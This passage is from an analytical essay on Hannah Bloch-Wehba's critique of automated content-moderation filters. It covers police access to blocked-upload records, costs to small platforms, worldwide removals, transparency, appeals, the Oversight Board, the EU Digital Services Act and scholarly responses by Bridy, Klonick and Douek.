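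Bloch-Wehba concedes that moderation without automation also harms people. Human moderators often work in "sweatshop-like" conditions and suffer serious trauma from seeing many disturbing posts in quick succession. Some come to believe the conspiracy theories they review. A filter that recognises a known image of child abuse spares moderators from looking at it again. EFF accepts this benefit, but notes that the people who train the models face similar conditions.

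Some of the harm to moderators comes from how companies treat them. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held design workshops with 33 moderation practitioners from industry and civil society. She blames current failures partly on exploitative labour practices and chronic underinvestment in safety. Companies could address both without filtering more. Still, the practitioners listed "proactive" among the qualities of good moderation, alongside "contextual" and "accountable", so they evidently did not object to acting early in itself.

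### Blocked uploads as police leads

When a filter blocks a post, the platform can keep a record of who tried to upload it. Bloch-Wehba imagines YouTube's filter for extremist videos blocking a user from uploading a television report on the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which the United States and the EU have listed as a terrorist organisation. In her example, police then subpoena the details of every user who has tried to upload a prohibited "terrorist" video.

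The list doesn't distinguish recruiters from people sharing the news. A YouTube reviewer might have cleared the news report, but the police have asked for everyone the filter caught. Because the filter screened material before publication, the people on the list may have published nothing. Bloch-Wehba doubts that a failed attempt to publish such material is always serious enough to justify police attention.

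Police still need legal authority to get the list. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars online services from volunteering users' communications to the police, and a company can contest an excessive demand in court. But the police in the hypothetical already have a subpoena. Legal process controls how they get the list, but it does little for the user if the law lets them ask for such a broad list in the first place.

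In *Content Moderation as Surveillance*, Bloch-Wehba (2022) argues that a platform may be able to hand over what its filter finds without even a subpoena. The Act lets a provider disclose communications that it obtained "inadvertently" and that appear to concern a crime, and a company could arguably say this of a filter's results. That reading seems strained to the extent that the company runs the filter to find such material.

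In 2017, the US government obtained a search warrant for records about a huge number of visitors to DisruptJ20, a website used to organise protests against Donald Trump's inauguration. Bloch-Wehba cites this as a precedent for broad demands, and thinks it "well within the realm of possibility" that police would similarly seek data on users flagged through the shared terrorism database.

The 2022 article is more convincing where it shows voluntary scanning leading to legal duties. A platform that chooses to scan for images of child sexual abuse must report any it finds, and the national clearing house passes the reports to the police. The EU's terrorist content regulation requires platforms to preserve removed material for six months for possible use by the authorities, but only if they removed it under an order or as part of specific measures that an authority requires. Purely voluntary filtering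 therefore does not trigger this duty.

Company policy sometimes protects users better than the law does. Google insisted on a warrant before giving police the location records of every device near a crime scene, although the government argued that police didn't need one. But a company can change its policy, and users have no right to hold it to the old one. Filtering can also hinder the police by deleting posts before they find them. The later article repeats her earlier conclusion that platforms and police are too entangled for official involvement to restrain the companies much.

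### Compliance costs and the market for filters

Bloch-Wehba warns that filtering mandates may strengthen the largest technology companies, even though many politicians favour stricter content rules because they want to curb those companies. Good filters are expensive to develop. Companies such as Google and Facebook have already built theirs, but a start-up has to fund its own or buy the technology, perhaps from a competitor. In 2019 Germany's data protection commissioner warned that the EU's Copyright Directive could produce an "oligopoly" of filter suppliers. Audible Magic, which sells copyright filters, lobbied the European Commission to make filtering compulsory.

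Bloch-Wehba says that a full assessment of competition lay outside the article's scope. Some legislators had already made allowances for smaller services. Germany's NetzDG exempted smaller networks, and the EU's terrorist content rules take a provider's size and means into account. Bloch-Wehba objects that the Copyright Directive applies to any service more than three years old, however small. That is true, but the directive also considers a service's size in determining how much it must do. Australia's law on violent material made no allowance for size.

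Since 2020, cost has probably become less of an obstacle for small platforms, but their dependence on large suppliers has become a bigger problem. A small platform can now adapt a general-purpose language model instead of building a classifier from scratch, and some of these models are free to download. But few companies can afford to train them. In the interview with Hendrix, Wisniak argued that a developer's choices carry over to every platform that uses its model. If Meta's model classified pro-Palestinian posts as terrorist content, a smaller site that relied on it would do the same unless someone there noticed and corrected it.

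Content ID has also favoured large copyright owners. Arnórsson and colleagues found that it flagged about 90% of works that major labels represent, against roughly 50% of other works. YouTube gives owners with large catalogues direct access, while smaller owners often have to go through an intermediary that takes a fee or a share of the revenue. Some smaller owners may reasonably decide that using Content ID isn't worth the trouble, so lack of access doesn't explain the whole gap.

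Ordinary users have even less influence. EFF wrote in its criticism of YouTube's first copyright report, which covered early 2021, that users have neither the time nor the money to lobby for improvements, and no comparable platform to move to. All this is evidence of unequal power around filters, but it doesn't establish that filtering laws have driven small platforms out of business, as one would expect from the cost argument.

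### Local rules, worldwide removals

Platforms usually check a post against their own terms of service before they consider local law, and those terms generally apply everywhere. They handled complaints under Germany's NetzDG this way, so a German complaint could lead a platform to remove a post for readers in Brazil, even if the post was lawful there. American copyright notices have had a similar effect, because platforms generally delete the material everywhere instead of blocking it only in the United States. If European officials persuade a company to widen its definition of extremism, the new definition also applies to users elsewhere, who had no say in it.

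Governments don't always intend content to be removed worldwide. Removal orders under the EU's terrorist content regulation, for instance, require blocking only within the EU. But in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, the Court of Justice held that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering worldwide removal.

Platforms could limit the effect by blocking material only in particular countries, and they do this for some content. But Arnórsson and colleagues also tested compositions that were under copyright in some countries and free to use in others, and Content ID failed to distinguish between the two groups of countries, even though it already allows copyright owners to set separate rules for each country.

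## Transparency, appeals and court orders: the article's remedies and its reception

In the last part of her article, Bloch-Wehba suggests regulating the use of filters through more disclosure, better appeals and a larger role for courts. She makes these suggestions tentatively and sees limits in each. She does not ask legislators to ban filters.

### Disclosure and audits

Platforms were already publishing transparency reports in 2019, but Bloch-Wehba argues that the reports' purpose had changed. Companies first issued them to tell users about government demands for data and removals, which helped show their independence from the state. Later they published removal figures to show governments that they were complying.

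The reports also missed much of what filters do. Germany's NetzDG and the draft EU rules on terrorist content required platforms to document how they dealt with specific complaints. If software blocks a post at upload, nobody can complain about it, so it may never appear in the reports. Bloch-Wehba therefore wants platforms to disclose how, when and why they screen posts in advance. The reasons matter most to her argument because these laws encourage filters without requiring them, and outsiders can't tell how far official pressure influenced a company's choice to filter unless they know why it did so.

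Bloch-Wehba also takes up Daphne Keller's point that a company's report contains only the company's own description of what it removed. If a platform reports removing a million terrorist posts, readers can't check whether it labelled them correctly. Bloch-Wehba suggests that platforms test whether their filters make more mistakes with some speakers, languages or contexts, and publish the results. She doubts that anyone would trust companies' audits of themselves, so she adds that regulators could carry out audits, support independent research or compel disclosure.

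To find the error rate, such an audit would have to check a random sample of all the filter's decisions, including those that nobody contested. On the 2025 figures for Content ID, YouTube could truthfully report that it reversed two thirds of disputed claims, or about 0.3% of all claims, but neither figure is the error rate. Bloch-Wehba doesn't discuss this, but it is a good reason to give outsiders access to the removed posts as well as to company statistics.

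### Appeals

The case for appeals starts from the resemblance between filters and prior restraints, which American law allows only with strict procedural safeguards. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must go to court and prove its case, that any restraint before the ruling must be brief, and that the ruling must come quickly. An upload filter reverses the burden, because the post stays blocked unless the user contests the decision.

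Bloch-Wehba values appeals partly because they make a platform explain its decisions. A user who learns which rule a post supposedly broke can contest the decision, or at least avoid the same problem in future posts. But she calls appeals "opaque and ineffective protections against over-deletion", and warns that they are hard to run at scale and expensive for small companies.

The invented filter from the previous section, which wrongly stopped 9,990 lawful posts out of a million uploads, illustrates the scale problem. If a tenth of those users appeal, a far higher share than on YouTube, and every appeal succeeds, the platform restores 999 posts and 8,991 stay blocked. Even the successful users have to wait, and by then a post about a protest or an election may no longer serve its purpose.

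### The Oversight Board and social media councils

Facebook's Oversight Board was the most prominent appeal body when Bloch-Wehba was writing, though it had not yet heard a case. Mark Zuckerberg had announced it in November 2018, and the company published its charter in September 2019 after workshops and a six-week public consultation. The Board was to hear appeals about individual posts and publish decisions that would bind the company.

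Bloch-Wehba calls review by Facebook's Oversight Board a "simulacrum of due process, unregulated by law or the Constitution". Facebook designed the procedure and decided what the Board could review. The charter did not cover appeals against account bans or how the company's algorithms rank and distribute posts. It also allowed Facebook, where feasible, to apply a ruling automatically to identical posts in a similar context, so a decision about one post could determine how a filter treated others.

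She finds more promise in social media councils, proposed voluntary bodies that would bring together platforms, users, civil society and governments. The campaign group ARTICLE 19 wanted councils that mainly decided cases, while a Stanford policy group preferred an advisory role. Either kind could cover several platforms and take up matters that Facebook kept from its Board, such as advertising and ranking. But councils would depend on voluntary compliance too, and Bloch-Wehba doubts that they could fund themselves without money from the states and companies they were meant to watch. HIIG's *Platform://Democracy* (2023), a research report from a Berlin internet institute, later devoted a chapter to whether councils could correct individual errors at scale under the Digital Services Act.

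The Board has done more than one would expect from her description. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, though it did not necessarily adopt them all. The Board has also written about automation in general, and its *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* discusses the classifiers that decide whether a post stays up, comes down or goes to a human reviewer.

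The Oversight Board's most instructive ruling on automated enforcement is probably the Colombian police cartoon case of 2022. Meta had added a cartoon of police officers beating someone to a bank of banned images, and its software then removed copies of it. Although 98% of the 215 users who appealed won, Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. The Board recommended that Meta publish error rates for these banks, which is close to what Bloch-Wehba had proposed.

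The Board did not decide its first case on an account ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), until June 2026. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after two posts showed a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised much of the process. Meta had acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Its public pages contradicted each other on whether a 30-day restriction followed five strikes or ten. Instagram also had no temporary suspension for rule-breaking, only a block on live broadcasting, a feature many users never use.

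More than 750 public comments met the Oversight Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who said that Meta had banned them without an explanation or a working appeal, in some cases for child exploitation material they had never posted. Many believed that software had made the decision and then rejected their appeal. The case did little to test those complaints, because Meta chose it and Meta's own experts had reviewed the account before disabling it. The Board still has no power to hear appeals from banned users. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta, but it called on platforms to disclose the role of automation and government requests in account bans, and to prioritise human review in borderline cases.

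So the gap Bloch-Wehba noticed in the 2019 charter mostly remains. Her broader criticism also applies, because the company decides whether the pilot becomes permanent.

### Court orders

Bloch-Wehba also considers a proposal that governments should need a formal order, subject to judicial review, before they can ask a platform to delete something. She attributes the idea to the legal scholar Molly Land, among others. This requirement would deal directly with police referrals, which bypass the courts.

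She supports the idea but is "not confident" that it goes far enough. A court can review a demand to delete a particular video, but it has no specific demand to review when a minister says that platforms must do better and a company responds by lowering the threshold at which its classifier deletes posts. Companies may also do more than anyone asked in order to head off legislation. Keller sardonically described this with a German phrase meaning roughly "preemptive obedience".

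This objection seems right. If the most important pressure is on the design of filters, the natural remedy would be to make officials and companies disclose their dealings about design. Bloch-Wehba says that shedding light on such arrangements is "integral" to accountability, but she doesn't work out a disclosure rule for them.

### What the Digital Services Act adopted

The Digital Services Act (DSA) turned much of this list into law, though its drafters could have drawn on many others who wanted similar measures. The table compares her proposals with the closest provisions in the DSA.

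| Proposal | Closest DSA provision | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose how, when and why filters run | Articles 14 and 15: platforms describe automated moderation in their terms, and report on its purposes, accuracy and possible error rate | Any account of informal government pressure |
| Publish error rates by speaker and language | Article 42: the largest platforms break accuracy figures down by official EU language | Figures for dialects, minorities, and languages such as Arabic |
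| Give users reasons | Article 17: hosts explain each restriction and whether they used automation to find or judge the post | The features that led a classifier to its result |
| Offer appeals | Article 20: users can complain free of charge, and software alone may not decide the complaint | Automatic correction for people who don't complain |
| Add review from outside the company | Article 21: certified bodies can hear disputes | Power to bind the platform |
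| Require outside audits | Article 37: the largest platforms pay for a yearly independent audit | Auditors whom the platform does not choose |
| Support independent research | Article 40: approved researchers can obtain data to study systemic risks | Access for research on other questions |
| Require court orders | Article 9: orders against illegal content must meet minimum standards | A requirement that a judge issue them |

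The duties on "the largest platforms" apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Small companies are exempt from the reporting and complaint rules, which addresses much of Bloch-Wehba's worry that appeals would burden start-ups.

Article 24 also requires platforms to send their explanations for removals to a public database, which is far more detailed than the reports she criticised. Keller's objection still applies, however, because the database contains the platform's description of each decision but not the post itself. Researchers can count how many posts a platform automatically removed as hate speech, but they need to get the posts some other way to check whether they were hate speech.

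Compliance has been slow. The DSA's duties have applied to Facebook and Instagram since August 2023. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were giving researchers inadequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It also preliminarily found that Meta had failed to provide simple tools for reporting illegal content or an effective way to challenge moderation decisions.

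On 30 November 2026 the Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) explains the changes, which Meta must make within four months. Users will reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Meta will separate those reports from complaints about breaches of its own rules, and will drop messages suggesting that users consult a lawyer first. People who appeal against a removal or demotion will be able to write their arguments in a text box and attach up to three files.

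Only the last change belongs among Bloch-Wehba's remedies. Easier reporting helps people who want a post taken down, and may well increase removals. The text box helps people whose posts Meta has already removed. Remarkably, they had to wait more than three years for it. Separating the two kinds of report could help her cause indirectly, by making it easier to see whether Meta removed a post because of the law or its own rules.

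Ströbele Romero (2026) points out in the German article *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements") that Meta's commitments saved the company from a possible fine and left the problem of unjustified account bans unsolved.

### How scholars received the article

The fullest published response, Annemarie Bridy's *Moderation's Excess*, is favourable. It appeared in March 2020 in *Jotwell*, an online journal subtitled "The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)". Reviewers there write about work they admire, so the lack of criticism is weak evidence of the article's quality. Bridy also had a connection to the article, which relies on her scholarship in several places.

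Bridy singles out the convergence of state and corporate power. She describes executives who suppress speech to suit "the prevailing political winds", to try to appease governments and so avoid regulation. She thought this especially worrying at a time of resurgent authoritarian nationalism. The emphasis is well chosen because the idea connects Bloch-Wehba's history of filters with her doubts about court orders.

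Bridy makes a stronger claim about competition than the article does. Bloch-Wehba wrote only that some people had argued that filtering mandates fall harder on small platforms and new entrants. Bridy states this as fact and uses it to support the article's cautious conclusion that such mandates "risk" entrenching the largest platforms.

Since then, scholars seem to have mostly cited the article to support their own arguments and seldom criticised it directly. The most prominent example is *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) by Kate Klonick, a law professor known for her study of how platforms govern speech. She calls the article "perhaps the best and most recent description" of the trade-offs in screening posts before publication. She also describes it as widely read, noting that it had 763 downloads from SSRN, an online archive for academic papers, by April 2023. The count had reached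 1,019 by June 2026, which is respectable for a specialised law article.

### Correcting posts or correcting systems

Klonick brought up the article in a dispute with Evelyn Douek. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek argues that lawmakers and academics wrongly picture moderation as a court system, in which moderators apply rules to one post at a time and users need more rights of appeal. Because platforms make so many decisions so fast, Douek argues, this approach produces "accountability theatre", and regulators should focus on the earlier choices that determine how a whole system behaves.

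The practical proposals include annual moderation plans, compliance reports and audits. In *Shifting the Content Moderation Paradigm* (2022), his *Jotwell* review of the draft, Ari Waldman also suggests staff whose only job is to argue for fair moderation, protected from departments with other priorities. He admires the paper but warns that compliance programmes, too, can become theatre.

Douek illustrates the "standard picture" with eight academic works, and, as Klonick points out, *Automation in Moderation* is not one of them. It would have been a poor example, because Bloch-Wehba had written two years earlier that appeals do not scale, that court orders do not address pressure on the design of filters, and that platforms adopt "symbolic structures of compliance" to avoid harder regulation. Her proposed audits of error rates across languages and groups are systemic remedies in Douek's sense.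 The main difference is that she keeps individual appeals and court orders as part of the answer, while Douek expects much less from them.

Klonick accepts that moderation is a system but says that scholars had been describing it that way for years. Her more substantive objection is that Douek sets individual rights against systemic reform when a sound system needs both. She also doubts that more reporting would end the theatre, and cites Ethan Bernstein's research on factories, which found that closer observation can make workers better at hiding what they do. She worries most about enforcement. Douek wants a government agency to oversee the "quality" of moderation, but Klonick thinks it is dangerous to give officials power over speech under an undefined standard, especially for screening before publication, which the public can't see.

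The Colombian cartoon case gives each side some support. As Douek would predict, more than 200 successful appeals did not lead Meta to remove the image from its bank. But the Board found the error through an individual appeal, and removing that one entry stopped the same mistake from recurring. An auditor might have found the error sooner, but only by examining that bank.

Klonick's worry about the agency applies to Bloch-Wehba's remedies too. Bloch-Wehba suggests government audits of filters, though she spends most of the article arguing that governments use platforms to control speech. An auditor who can demand fewer mistaken removals can also demand that a filter catch more. The DSA has this problem. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, if necessary by changing their moderation systems, and the European Commission supervises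 the result. Those risks include both the spread of illegal content and harm to free expression, so the Commission could press a platform to filter more or less. Independent researchers are a safer check in this respect, because they can publish a filter's error rate but cannot order a platform to change it.
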